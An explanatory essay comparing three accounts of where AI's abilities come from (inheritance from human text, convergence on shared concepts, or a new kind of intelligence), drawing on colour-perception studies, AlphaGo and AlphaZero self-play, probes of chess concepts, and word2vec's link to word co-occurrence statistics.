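# Does AI Inherit Human Concepts, Converge on Human Thinking, or Think in a New Way?

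## Three accounts of where AI's abilities come from, and the gaps each predicts

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from enormous amounts of text. By late 2026 the best of them match or exceed people at many intellectual tasks, and researchers disagree about why. Some think the models use concepts that people had already built into language. Others think that any capable learner ends up with much the same concepts, because making sense of the world requires them. Still others think the models are a new kind of intelligence, whose strengths and failures need not match those of humans. Each view implies a different forecast of where AI will fall short, so the disagreement is at least partly testable.

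### A question about colour

In 2025 psychologists at Johns Hopkins University asked 19 people blind from birth, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 questions such as how many colours a fairy tale book or an instruction manual usually has. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues describe the test in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*. It used 30 pairs of objects of similar shape. In each pair, having many colours helps one object do its job but not the other. For example, colour marks the flavour of fruit candies but doesn't help mild painkillers work.

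GPT-4 did fairly well. Like both blind and sighted people, it gave more colours to objects whose colour serves their purpose. Its estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of individual participants in either group, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. People agreed with each other somewhat more. Sighted participants correlated at 0.72 with a separate sighted group, and blind participants at 0.59 with that same group. Some of the model's answers were odd, and the one for scrapbooking tape was the worst. When the experimenters asked for reasons, its answer about manuals began "Most I've seen", a phrase that comes from the sighted people who wrote its training text, since GPT-4 has never seen a manual.

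GPT-4 may have borrowed a human concept of colour from the text of sighted people, who have written a lot about bright storybooks. It may instead have rediscovered the concept, since a learner that works out what objects are for might infer on its own that things made for children tend to be colourful. Or it may rely on a memory for text that no human has, a possibility that Hauptman and colleagues leave open. They conclude that people and the model learn about colour in partly different ways. Their main evidence is that, when they compared only the differences within pairs, GPT-4 tracked the blind participants (0.60) and had no reliable relation to the sighted ones (0.23). But those numbers would also fit a simpler explanation, that blind people and GPT-4 agree because both depend on language, and thirty pairs are too few to settle the question.

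### Concepts, representations and embeddings

In this dispute, a concept is a distinction that a mind or a model represents and uses to sort cases, predict or act. "Red" and "felony" are both concepts. Some researchers use a stricter definition. In *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) describe human concepts as mental models of categories, situations and events that include knowledge of causes. By that definition, a person who has the concept of a felony can also say what would follow if the law changed.

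A representation is the pattern of numbers that a neural network uses to stand for an input or some feature of it. Written out as a list, the pattern is called an embedding. In an example from Ramidi and Scharp's *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the embeddings for "cat" and "kitten" point in nearly the same direction, while the embedding for "truck" points somewhere else. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The individual numbers mean nothing on their own. If engineers train the same network twice from different random starts, "cat" will point in a different direction each time, but its position relative to "kitten" and "truck" will be much the same.

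This makes it possible to compare systems that share no units, such as a text model and a human eye. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) did so for colour in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* They took the 18 most common English colour terms and computed how similar each pair was in a language model's embeddings. They then did the same in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look to people. The correlation between the two resulting 18-by-18 tables is the representational similarity, which measures how closely the similarities between colours in the model match those in CIELAB.

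BERT, an early language model from Google, reached at best 0.26 on this measure, and the correlation vanished when the researchers shuffled the colours. Larger models did better than smaller ones. Simple counts of which words occur near each other reached 0.17, so part of the layout of colour can be recovered from ordinary text without a language model. *From task structures to world models* (2023) considers the low figures significant because colour space is about as simple as a perceptual domain gets and people write about colour all the time. The results also depend heavily on the choice of measure. When Abdou and colleagues fitted a linear map from embeddings to colour coordinates, 30 or 40 of the embedding's dimensions accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation.

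A match of this kind shows that the model contains information about colour, but not whether the model uses it. According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), most philosophical theories of representation require both that an internal state reliably carry information about a feature and that this information guide what the system does. Researchers test whether a model uses information by erasing it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. In published experiments, when they erased information about whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, the model started to get its verbs wrong.

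### How a current model is made

Training begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict a very large body of mostly human-made text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Given "To be or not to", it should put most of its probability on "be". The penalty for each guess is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the actual next token. If that token is "be", the penalty is about 0.1 when the network gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when it gave it 0.01. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's weights to lower the penalty, and the process repeats over trillions of words.

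Some of those guesses require very little. Lupyan et al. (2026) point out in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* that a table of word frequencies is enough to learn that "morning" often follows "Good". But a good guess at the verb after "The keys to the cabinet" depends on tracking that the subject is the keys, not the cabinet, and a good guess at the last word of a worked physics problem depends on something like doing the physics.

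Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but follows instructions badly. Engineers then train it further on example conversations and on human rankings of its answers. The most capable models also go through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the steps that led to a reward more likely. In mathematics and programming, the reward is often verifiable, meaning that it depends on an automatic check, such as whether the answer is correct or the code passes a test. This stage matters for the dispute because the model produces the attempts itself, and people need to supply only the problems and the checks, not worked solutions.

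None of this settles what a trained model can do. Millière and Buckner call the inference from "its training rewarded next-token prediction" to "it only predicts tokens" the "redescription fallacy". Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the same point by comparing models with humans. At the level where a language model predicts tokens, a person predicts sense data, and few people conclude from this that humans cannot think.

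### The three accounts

On the **inheritance account**, AI's general abilities come mainly from conceptual structure that people put into text, images and labels. Lupyan et al. argue that a language holds thousands of ready-made abstractions that are far easier to learn than to invent. For example, hardly anyone could devise a system for naming exact quantities, but every child in a numerate culture learns one, and people without number words struggle to keep exact quantities in mind. A network that learns to predict text has to recover the structure behind it, which is the world as humans categorize it. Levine (2025), in *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, suggests less flatteringly that language models may never have learned how the world works in the way people do, and that training on text may be an extremely indirect way of scanning human brains and making a crude copy. Lupyan et al.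 would not count dependence on language against AI, since they think human intelligence depends on it too.

The **convergence account** holds that capable learners arrive at similar concepts, including human ones, because the world and its tasks require them. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) treat photographs and sentences as different projections of an underlying reality, Z. They argue that a network has to model Z to model either projection well enough, so image and text networks should develop similar representations. Fewer representations are good enough for ten tasks than for two, so networks that can do nearly everything have few options left. They add that learners with different senses may stop short of full agreement, since touch conveys a ball's shape but not its colour.

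The **new-kind account** treats AI as a different sort of intelligence, whose workings and pattern of strengths need not resemble ours. The idea goes back at least to the philosopher Aaron Sloman. In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, Sloman (1984) proposed mapping a large space of possible designs instead of looking for one line between things with minds and things without. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) includes in this space the animals on Earth, extraterrestrials, minds that evolution could have produced but didn't, and every AI that people might build. Human minds occupy a small region of the space, and a machine that writes good English may be far from it.

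Mitchell and Krakauer describe a case in which a model matched many human answers by a very different route. BERT scored close to human level on a test of whether statements fit an argument. Other researchers then found that single words such as "not" gave away many of the answers, and when they removed those cues, BERT's score fell to roughly chance. The usual conclusion is that BERT had relied on shortcuts. But Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that if correlations at sufficient scale produce abilities that people lack, it may no longer make sense to call them shortcuts, and they might instead be described as a new form of understanding. They mention the "alien" intuition that observers saw in AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program.

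### How far the accounts compete

The three accounts answer different questions, so all three could be true, though much of the argument assumes that only one can be. The inheritance account addresses where a model's concepts come from, the convergence account addresses why those concepts resemble ours where they do, and the new-kind account addresses how the resulting process works and what it is good at. For example, GPT-4 could have learned colour words from human writers, could have arranged them much as any learner that had to predict which things look alike would, and could still answer questions about them by a process unlike anything in a human head.

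How much weight each account deserves is still disputed, and the answer depends mainly on how many human concepts were optional. Anything that has to count seems to need a concept of exact number, whereas "felony" looks like a local invention. If most human concepts are like exact number, inheriting them gives a machine a head start, and a machine without our books would reach similar concepts more slowly. If most are like "felony", a machine without our books would end up with other concepts or with few. Lupyan et al. lean towards the second view. They write that vocabularies are products of collective intelligence, even though words may seem to mark divisions that exist in nature.

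The table shows what each account predicts in its pure form. Only some of the entries come directly from proponents. The others follow from the logic of the accounts, and a defender of any of them could reasonably dispute the wording.

| Question | Inheritance account | Convergence account | New-kind account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do the gaps lie? | Where people left little record: touch, movement, tacit skill, things too obvious to write down | Where the training data and tasks give too narrow a view of the world | In places that human difficulty does not predict (a jagged profile) |
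| Does scale close them? | Only while there is more human material to learn from | Yes, if data and tasks grow more varied; larger models should also grow more alike and more brain-like | Some close and others may open; greater ability need not bring greater resemblance |
| Do AI's errors resemble human errors? | Often: the misconceptions and biases of the people who wrote the text | More and more, as models improve | Often not, and correct answers too may rest on cues no person would use |
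| What happens beyond the edge of human knowledge? | Strong recombination of known ideas, few new concepts | Progress continues, towards concepts that people could also reach | Progress may continue by routes that people find hard to follow |

The convergence account makes the most exact predictions about scale. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives three: models should match recordings of brain activity better when they are larger, when their training covers more tasks, and when they handle images as well as text. Doubters point to how much experience machines need. The example in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* is Waymo's driving software, which has covered more than 200 million miles, hundreds of human lifetimes of driving, and can still drive in circles for no apparent reason. This fits poorly with the idea that more experience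 alone leads a learner to human concepts. It is less clear which of the other two accounts it supports, because driving is poorly documented in text and the machine may also simply do it differently from people.

Errors are harder to interpret than the table suggests. Millière and Buckner cite models that could solve advanced mathematics but failed on variations of the old riddle about a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers. The likely cause is that the models had absorbed the familiar version of the riddle from human text and gave the familiar answer, which fits the inheritance account. The failure can look like evidence for the new-kind account instead, because no adult who could do the mathematics would make that mistake.

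### Why resemblance cannot decide between inheritance and convergence

Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more probable under the first. Suppose researchers find that a text-trained model groups colours, animals or emotions much as people do. The inheritance account predicts this because people wrote the text. The convergence account also predicts it because people and the model are tracking the same world. The finding is about equally probable under both accounts, so it barely helps us choose between them. It does count against a strong form of the new-kind account.

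The training data makes it hard to tell where a regularity in a model came from. The world shaped human minds, human minds produced the text, and the text shaped the model, so the regularity could have entered at any of these steps. Training on images or sound instead of text does not fully avoid this problem. Ramidi and Scharp accept that networks trained separately on text, vision and audio share a common geometry, but they deny that this reveals a fundamental level of reality, because people generated all of the data under human conditions on Earth. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic worry that some of the measured agreement between models may be spurious as the space of possible correlations expands.

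One better test is to give a learner no human data. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, is the best-known case. If such a learner arrives at concepts that human players recognise, it cannot have copied them, although people still chose the game and wrote its rules. Lupyan et al. propose a broader comparison between networks trained on language and networks trained only on other data, with both tested on non-linguistic versions of the same tasks. They expect the networks without language to do well at the kinds of intelligence that animals have, but to struggle with analogies, reasoning about other minds, and learning a wide range of skills that survival never required. The convergence account predicts a much smaller difference if the data are rich enough.

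Skills that people never wrote down offer another test. Levine observes that models trained to predict video have so far not matched what next-token prediction achieved with language, although video shows far more of the physical world. He takes this as a sign that language models skipped the hard part of learning about the world. But failure at an unwritten skill doesn't by itself favour inheritance over convergence, because convergence also predicts failure when a model lacks the relevant input, as with colour and touch. Convergence would be harder to defend if a model had ample input and still fell short. Success at a skill with almost no written record would count against inheritance.

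When a model solves a problem that no person had solved, such as an open conjecture in mathematics, it cannot have copied the solution, but it could have copied every technique the solution uses. The contents of the proof are therefore stronger evidence than the fact that a model found it. If the inheritance account is right, we would expect a proof assembled from published techniques. A new concept that mathematicians adopt and find natural would favour convergence, and a proof that checks line by line but that nobody can explain would favour the new-kind account.

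## Game-playing programs with and without human examples, 2016 to 2025

Board games provide a clean test of where a machine's concepts come from. Between 2015 and 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built programs that learned Go from human examples, and then others that learned it from the rules alone. Any human ideas in the rules-only programs must have come from the game itself.

### AlphaGo and move 37

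In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Go has far too many possible games for a computer to search them all, and according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist had found rules of thumb that judged positions well. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes DeepMind's first Go program, AlphaGo, which relied on two neural networks instead. A policy network gave each possible next move a probability, so the program could ignore most moves. A value network estimated who would win from a given position, so the program did not have to play every line to the end.

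AlphaGo's policy network first learned to imitate people from 30 million expert moves, according to the World Economic Forum (2017). ZME Science reports that it predicted the human move 57 per cent of the time. It then improved by playing against itself, and the value network learned to predict the winners of such games. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

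People remember that match mainly for move 37 of the second game. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, at a stage when strong players normally keep to the third and fourth lines. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, call the move an exceptionally strong and novel idea that surprised both Lee and the commentators. DeepMind's team said afterwards that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human choosing it at about one in 10,000. Imitation alone would almost never have produced the move, so AlphaGo found it through search and self-play. But AlphaGo had also trained on millions of human moves, and the match could not show how much its play depended on them.

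### How a search and a network improve each other

In October 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without human games, starting from random play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes its training as a loop in which a neural network guides a search and the search then corrects the network.

1. The network takes the current position and produces p, a probability for every possible move, and v, an estimate of how likely the player to move is to win.
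2. The program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a path through the possible continuations, always taking the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus for exploring, equal to c × P × √T ÷ (1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move, N is how often simulations have tried it, T is how often they have tried all the moves from that position, and c is a constant.
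3. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates Q for every move along the path.
4. After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts into search probabilities, π, and uses them to choose its move. It plays both sides this way until the game ends, and records the result as z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
5. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term moves v towards the actual result, and the second moves p towards π. The loop then starts again with the new network.

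If the network gives a move a probability of 5 per cent but the move leads to good positions, the search might try it in 40 per cent of its simulations. Training will then raise the 5 per cent towards 40, and the next search will examine that move earlier and more deeply. The loop works because looking ahead reveals mistakes in the network's first estimate, and because the rules determine who won.

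AlphaGo Zero played much better when it used search to look ahead. The final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played the move it rated most probable, and 5,185 with search. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games.

### What the human examples were worth

Two months later DeepMind applied almost the same loop to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go in a program called AlphaZero, training a separate network for each game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report the results in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

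| Program | Human examples | Training | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Yes | Several months | 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero, short run | None | 3 days, 4.9 million games | 100–0 against the 2016 AlphaGo |
| AlphaGo Zero, long run | None | 40 days, 29 million games | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | None | Passed Stockfish after 4 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
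| AlphaZero, shogi | None | Passed Elmo in under 2 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | None | Passed the 2016 AlphaGo after 8 hours | 60–40 against the short-run AlphaGo Zero |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that judged positions by features people had chosen. AlphaZero's training times look short partly because it generated its games on 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips.

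The 100–0 score exaggerates the disadvantage of using human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. The team trained several network designs on the same set of games and found that two of the changes made since AlphaGo each added around 600 Elo points. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used the new design and the same learning algorithm, but started from human games and kept some hand-designed features. It had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online, but still lost heavily to the version of AlphaGo Zero that trained for longer.

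The team also trained a copy of AlphaGo Zero's network only to predict human moves, and it predicted 60.4 per cent of them correctly. This network played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours, despite being worse at predicting human moves. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have been learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". A more mundane explanation is that a network trained only to imitate stops improving once it has learned to imitate, while AlphaGo Zero kept improving.

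Much of what AlphaGo Zero learned would be familiar to a Go player. After 3 hours of training it chased captures greedily, as beginners do, and by 19 hours it was playing for influence and territory. It rediscovered joseki, the corner sequences that professionals memorise, and later came to favour previously unknown variations. But it didn't learn everything in the order people do. Ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, are among the first things people learn, and AlphaGo Zero mastered them only much later.

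AlphaZero's chess had a similar mix of familiar and unfamiliar features. It independently found all 12 of the most popular human openings. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network focused the search on promising lines. Silver and colleagues call this arguably a more "human-like" way to search, although humans examine far fewer positions than AlphaZero did.

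### Human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

A program may play a human opening without having the concepts behind it. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021, published in PNAS in 2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for the concepts directly in AlphaZero's network. They used probes, simple formulas meant to read a concept off a network's internal numbers.

Each of the 20 main layers of AlphaZero's chess network produces 16,384 numbers for a position. To look for mobility, or how freely the pieces can move, the researchers used a probe, a weighted sum of one layer's numbers with the weights chosen to match Stockfish's mobility score as closely as possible. A penalty pushed most of the weights to zero, which made it harder for the probe to compute the concept itself. They fitted the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on positions they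 had held back. They repeated this for every layer and many stages of training, using the concepts in Stockfish's evaluation and 116 of their own, such as pins and forks.

The first of two controls applied the same probes to the raw board to check that the network added something. The second used the probes to predict random numbers.

The network contained many of the concepts. By step 64,000 of a million in training, a probe halfway through the network could predict Stockfish's overall assessment of a position with an r² above 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Some layers also held information about whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network was looking ahead a little without any search.

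The concepts appeared in a recognisable order during training. When the researchers tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluations from human concepts, material (the value of the pieces on the board) began to matter at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000. Standard openings appeared between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, and by 128,000 the relative values of the pieces were close to those in chess books. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's authors, compared games between successive versions before seeing these measurements, and he also thought that the program had learned material first and king safety later.

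The probes did badly on many concepts involving pawns, and on Stockfish's combined score for threats. A low score could mean that AlphaZero lacked the concept, that it valued threats differently from Stockfish, or that it stored the information in a form that a simple weighted sum could not recover. High scores are also ambiguous, because a probe may pick up something that merely tends to accompany the concept. McGrath and colleagues say that they measured correlation, not causation. The method also could not find a concept that people had never named, because the researchers had to supply each concept in advance.

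AlphaZero's choice of first moves in chess developed differently from that of human players. In recorded games from before 1800, nearly everyone playing White opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and players tried more alternatives over the following centuries. AlphaZero started with all 20 legal first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down.

Separate training runs also produced different opening preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening, two of four runs strongly favoured the Berlin defence for Black, and the other two favoured the older reply of moving the rook's pawn. Chess theory treats these replies as roughly equal. Concepts developed similarly across the runs, so it seems that what a learner ends up with depends partly on the game and partly on chance.

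### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had found

Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that such probes could not find. They first ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through AlphaZero's network. In a late layer, AlphaZero's games produced patterns that varied along 8,269 independent directions, and human games produced patterns that varied along 7,857. This gap of about 5 per cent suggested that AlphaZero's games might contain something that human games lacked.

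To find individual concepts, the researchers looked at positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it had rejected. They represented each candidate concept as a direction v in the network's internal space. If z is the network's internal numbers at a position, v·z had to be at least as high along the chosen line as along the rejected ones. Of the directions that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest total weight to keep the concept simple.

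This gave them many candidate concepts, which they filtered in two stages. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's test positions. They then trained it on example positions and checked whether it improved on new ones. Training on randomly chosen AlphaZero positions helped much less. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second tested whether a concept was new, and kept it only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could. It removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in every 100 of the original candidates.

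Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They solved a first set, studied AlphaZero's solutions to it, and tried a new set based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Their scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. Of the 13 concepts, results improved on 8, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

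One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop elsewhere, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but here the pawn's advance exposed Black's king just enough that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. Another plan, in which White advanced a pawn in front of its own king, struck the grandmaster as "not natural".

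*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, also reports a lesson that failed. The concept involved giving up a pawn to gain space, and one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a similar position afterwards. The researchers suspect that players learn early to get the king to safety and to count material, and that these habits narrow what they consider. AlphaZero had no such habits, and because it trained only against itself, it also had no reason to choose a simpler move or set traps for a tired opponent.

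The players' scores rose, but the gains are hard to interpret. With four puzzles per concept, one lucky guess changes a score a lot. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and say the lesson may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves. A control group that studied ordinary AlphaZero positions would have helped to rule this out, as a similar control did for the machine student. One of the four players, Kramnik, already knew AlphaZero's style well.

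### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew on 70 years of AI research to argue that general methods that use computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. Researchers usually work as if their computing power were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But computation keeps getting cheaper, so within a few years far more of it is available, and the methods that can use it overtake those that depend on human knowledge. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

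Sutton also claimed that the contents of minds are too complex to build in by hand. He argued that researchers should stop giving machines simple theories of space, objects, other agents or symmetry, and should build in only the methods that can discover them. DeepMind's programs offer a small test of this. AlphaGo Zero's designers built in the fact that a Go position means the same thing when rotated or reflected. AlphaZero, without this built-in knowledge, still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero with the shorter training run 60–40. This is weak evidence for Sutton's claim, because the two programs also differed in how much computation they used.

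In the essay, Sutton was criticising knowledge that programmers write into a system. The inheritance account concerns knowledge that a system learns from human data, so his criticism does not apply to it. A language model learns this way, using a general method and an enormous amount of computation. It follows Sutton's advice about method while depending heavily on what people have written, so supporters of both his essay and the inheritance account can cite it as an example.

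The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that Sutton's insight keeps proving right but asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for it to apply.

### Rules, simulators and scores

Games suit this approach unusually well. AlphaGo Zero had no human examples, but its designers gave it perfect knowledge of the rules. It used the rules during its search to work out exactly which position would follow each move, and at the end of a game to decide who had won. Silver and colleagues write that their approach applies most directly to games where one side's gain is the other's loss and no information is hidden.

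Outside games, these conditions mostly fail. A doctor cannot try 1,600 treatments on a patient, starting over each time, and any simulation of the patient will be wrong in ways that nobody has noticed. A search would tend to favor treatments that work only because of those errors, since they would look like discoveries in the simulation. Scoring is also a problem, because people disagree about what makes a good essay or policy, and a policy's results may take decades to appear.

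Hidden information seems to be the least serious of these obstacles. *AlphaZe∗∗* found AlphaZero-like methods "surprisingly strong" in games where players cannot see everything. A missing simulator or score is more serious, because the program then has nothing to learn from. Mathematics and programming are partial exceptions because their rewards can be verified. Sutton and David Silver, the lead author of the AlphaGo papers, have since argued that learning from experience can work far beyond games.

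The objection also affects how much we can conclude from the overlap in concepts. AlphaZero and a grandmaster see the same complete board and have the same goal. In most other settings, a machine and a person have different senses and goals, so they are less likely to think alike. Chess may therefore show about as much agreement as we should expect anywhere.

### What the games show about the three accounts

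This evidence supports the convergence account most. AlphaZero could not have copied king safety or mobility from human games, but it developed something close to both because they help win at chess. In this respect, the two concepts are more like exact number than like "felony". Human examples gave Go programs an early advantage, but a program trained without them developed many of the same ideas and then went beyond them.

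These experiments refute only the strongest version of the inheritance account, which holds that human-like concepts can come only from human material. The account's main claim is about general abilities, which AlphaZero lacked, since each of its networks could play only the game it was trained on. The experiments do not show that self-play could produce a machine that can write a letter, diagnose an illness and explain a joke.

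The important evidence for the new-kind account is move 37, the new joseki and the concepts that survived Schut and colleagues' filters. These show that experts had missed good ideas despite centuries of play. They do not show that the ideas are alien, because grandmasters learned at least some of them within a few lessons, and the parts of each plan were often familiar. However, the researchers deliberately kept only concepts that another network could learn from a few examples, so their method would have discarded any concepts AlphaZero has that are too complicated to teach.

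## Human structure in image labels and text, 2013 to 2023

AlphaZero learned from rules and a score, but most of the AI that people use today started with photographs that people had labelled and text that people had written for one another. In the decade after 2013, researchers studied what networks picked up from this material. Much of it was recognisably human, though some of it had gone unnoticed in the data.

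### How word counts carry meaning

Nobody has to tell a program that bananas and lemons are alike, because the words around them already show it. Both appear near "yellow", "peel" and "ripe". Raw counts are a poor guide, since "the" appears near everything, so linguists use pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

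PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b)) ]

An invented collection has a million pairs, each a word and one of its neighbours. "Banana" is the word in 1,000 of them.

| Neighbour | Pairs with this neighbour | Expected with "banana" by chance | Observed with "banana" | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 2,000 | 2 | 60 | log 30 = 3.4 |
| the | 60,000 | 60 | 60 | log 1 = 0 |
| blue | 2,000 | 2 | 1 | log 0.5 = −0.7 |

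"Yellow" and "the" both appear beside "banana" 60 times, but only "yellow" is informative about bananas. Scoring how informative each possible neighbour is gives every word a long row of numbers, and words with similar meanings tend to have similar rows.

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google introduced word2vec, a program that learned a much shorter embedding, or vector, for each word. It trained by estimating whether a word and its neighbour came from real text or the program had drawn the neighbour at random. Each estimate depended only on w·c, the dot product of the word's vector and the neighbour's vector. Training used k random pairs for every real one.

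A year later Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what this game teaches. Suppose a pair turns up R times in real text and F times among the random draws. The best estimate that it is real is R ÷ (R + F), and word2vec's formula gives that value only when w·c equals log(R ÷ F). Filling in the counts turns this into

w·c = PMI(w, c) − log k

With five random pairs for every real one, the target for "banana" and "yellow" is 3.4 − 1.6, or 1.8. Multiplying every word vector by every neighbour vector therefore approximately rebuilds the whole PMI table, with each entry lowered by the same constant. Mathematicians call this factorising the table.

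The result is exact only if the vectors are long enough for every product to vary freely. According to *InfiniteWalk* (2020), the proof assumes at least as many numbers per vector as there are words in the vocabulary. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary, taken from English Wikipedia, had 189,533 words, and their longest vectors had 1,000 numbers. In practice, word2vec has to compress the table, and it fits common pairs more closely than rare ones. Huh and colleagues later used PMI in a proof about why networks might converge.

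### Analogies as arithmetic

Word2vec became famous because it seemed to solve analogies by adding and subtracting word vectors. "Paris" minus "France" plus "Japan", for example, gives a point near "Tokyo".

PMI explains why this can work. Subtracting the "France" row from the "Paris" row gives, for each column, the logarithm of how many times as common that neighbour is near "Paris" as near "France". If "mayor" is eight times as common near "Paris" as near "France", and the ratio is the same for "Tokyo" and "Japan", both subtractions give log 8 in the "mayor" column. If the two results matched in every column, Paris − France would equal Tokyo − Japan, and the analogy would follow by rearranging. Compression roughly preserves this because each entry in the table depends linearly on the word's vector.

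This is never true of every column. "Seine" is common near "Paris" and rare near both "Tokyo" and "Japan", so its column doesn't match. The arithmetic works best when a relation affects a word's neighbours in a regular way and other differences are small.

Levy and Goldberg tested word2vec and a PMI table with its negative entries set to zero on about 19,000 questions, half about grammar and half about facts such as capital cities. The best word2vec vectors got 62 per cent right. The table got 66 per cent without any network, so at least for these questions the structure came from the text. Word2vec did better on purely grammatical questions such as "good is to best as smart is to what?", getting 63 per cent right compared with the table's 47.

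Two choices in the method also raised these scores. Levy and Goldberg used a variant of the arithmetic that multiplies similarities, and the test excluded the three words in the question as answers. The linguist Tal Linzen pointed out in 2016 that without this exclusion, the nearest vector is often one of those three words. Word2vec gave each word a single vector, so the bank of a river and a bank that lends money shared one. Later language models such as BERT avoid this by computing a new vector each time a word appears.

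### Colour, pitch and taste in text-only models

If word counts contain facts about capital cities, they may also contain facts about how things look and sound. The colour study by Abdou and colleagues found a modest match between language models and human colour vision, using data from 51 English speakers who each named 330 colour samples.

Warm colours such as red and yellow matched better than cool ones. Earlier research had found that people in many cultures communicate about warm colours more efficiently, perhaps because the objects they care about tend to be warm-coloured and backgrounds tend to be cool. Abdou and colleagues conjecture that this difference shows up in the statistics of text. Colour words also matched worse if they often appear in fixed phrases such as "Red Army" or "Black Death". Both patterns suggest that the models learned about colour from how people talk about it,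 which distorted what they learned. Two models trained on images as well as text did about as well as the text-only ones.

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, extended the question to other senses. They gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 written descriptions of two stimuli, such as the frequencies of two tones or the computer codes for two colours, and asked how similar the two were. They averaged ten ratings for each pair. The correlations between these averages and human ratings reached 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness, 0.84 for colour, 0.57 for spoken consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre. The result for consonants is better than it looks, because ratings from two halves of the human group correlated at only 0.63.

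Western listeners hear two notes an octave apart as especially alike, even though one has twice the frequency of the other. The models' pitch ratings also rose sharply at exactly 12 semitones, or one octave, an effect that a simple comparison of numbers would miss.

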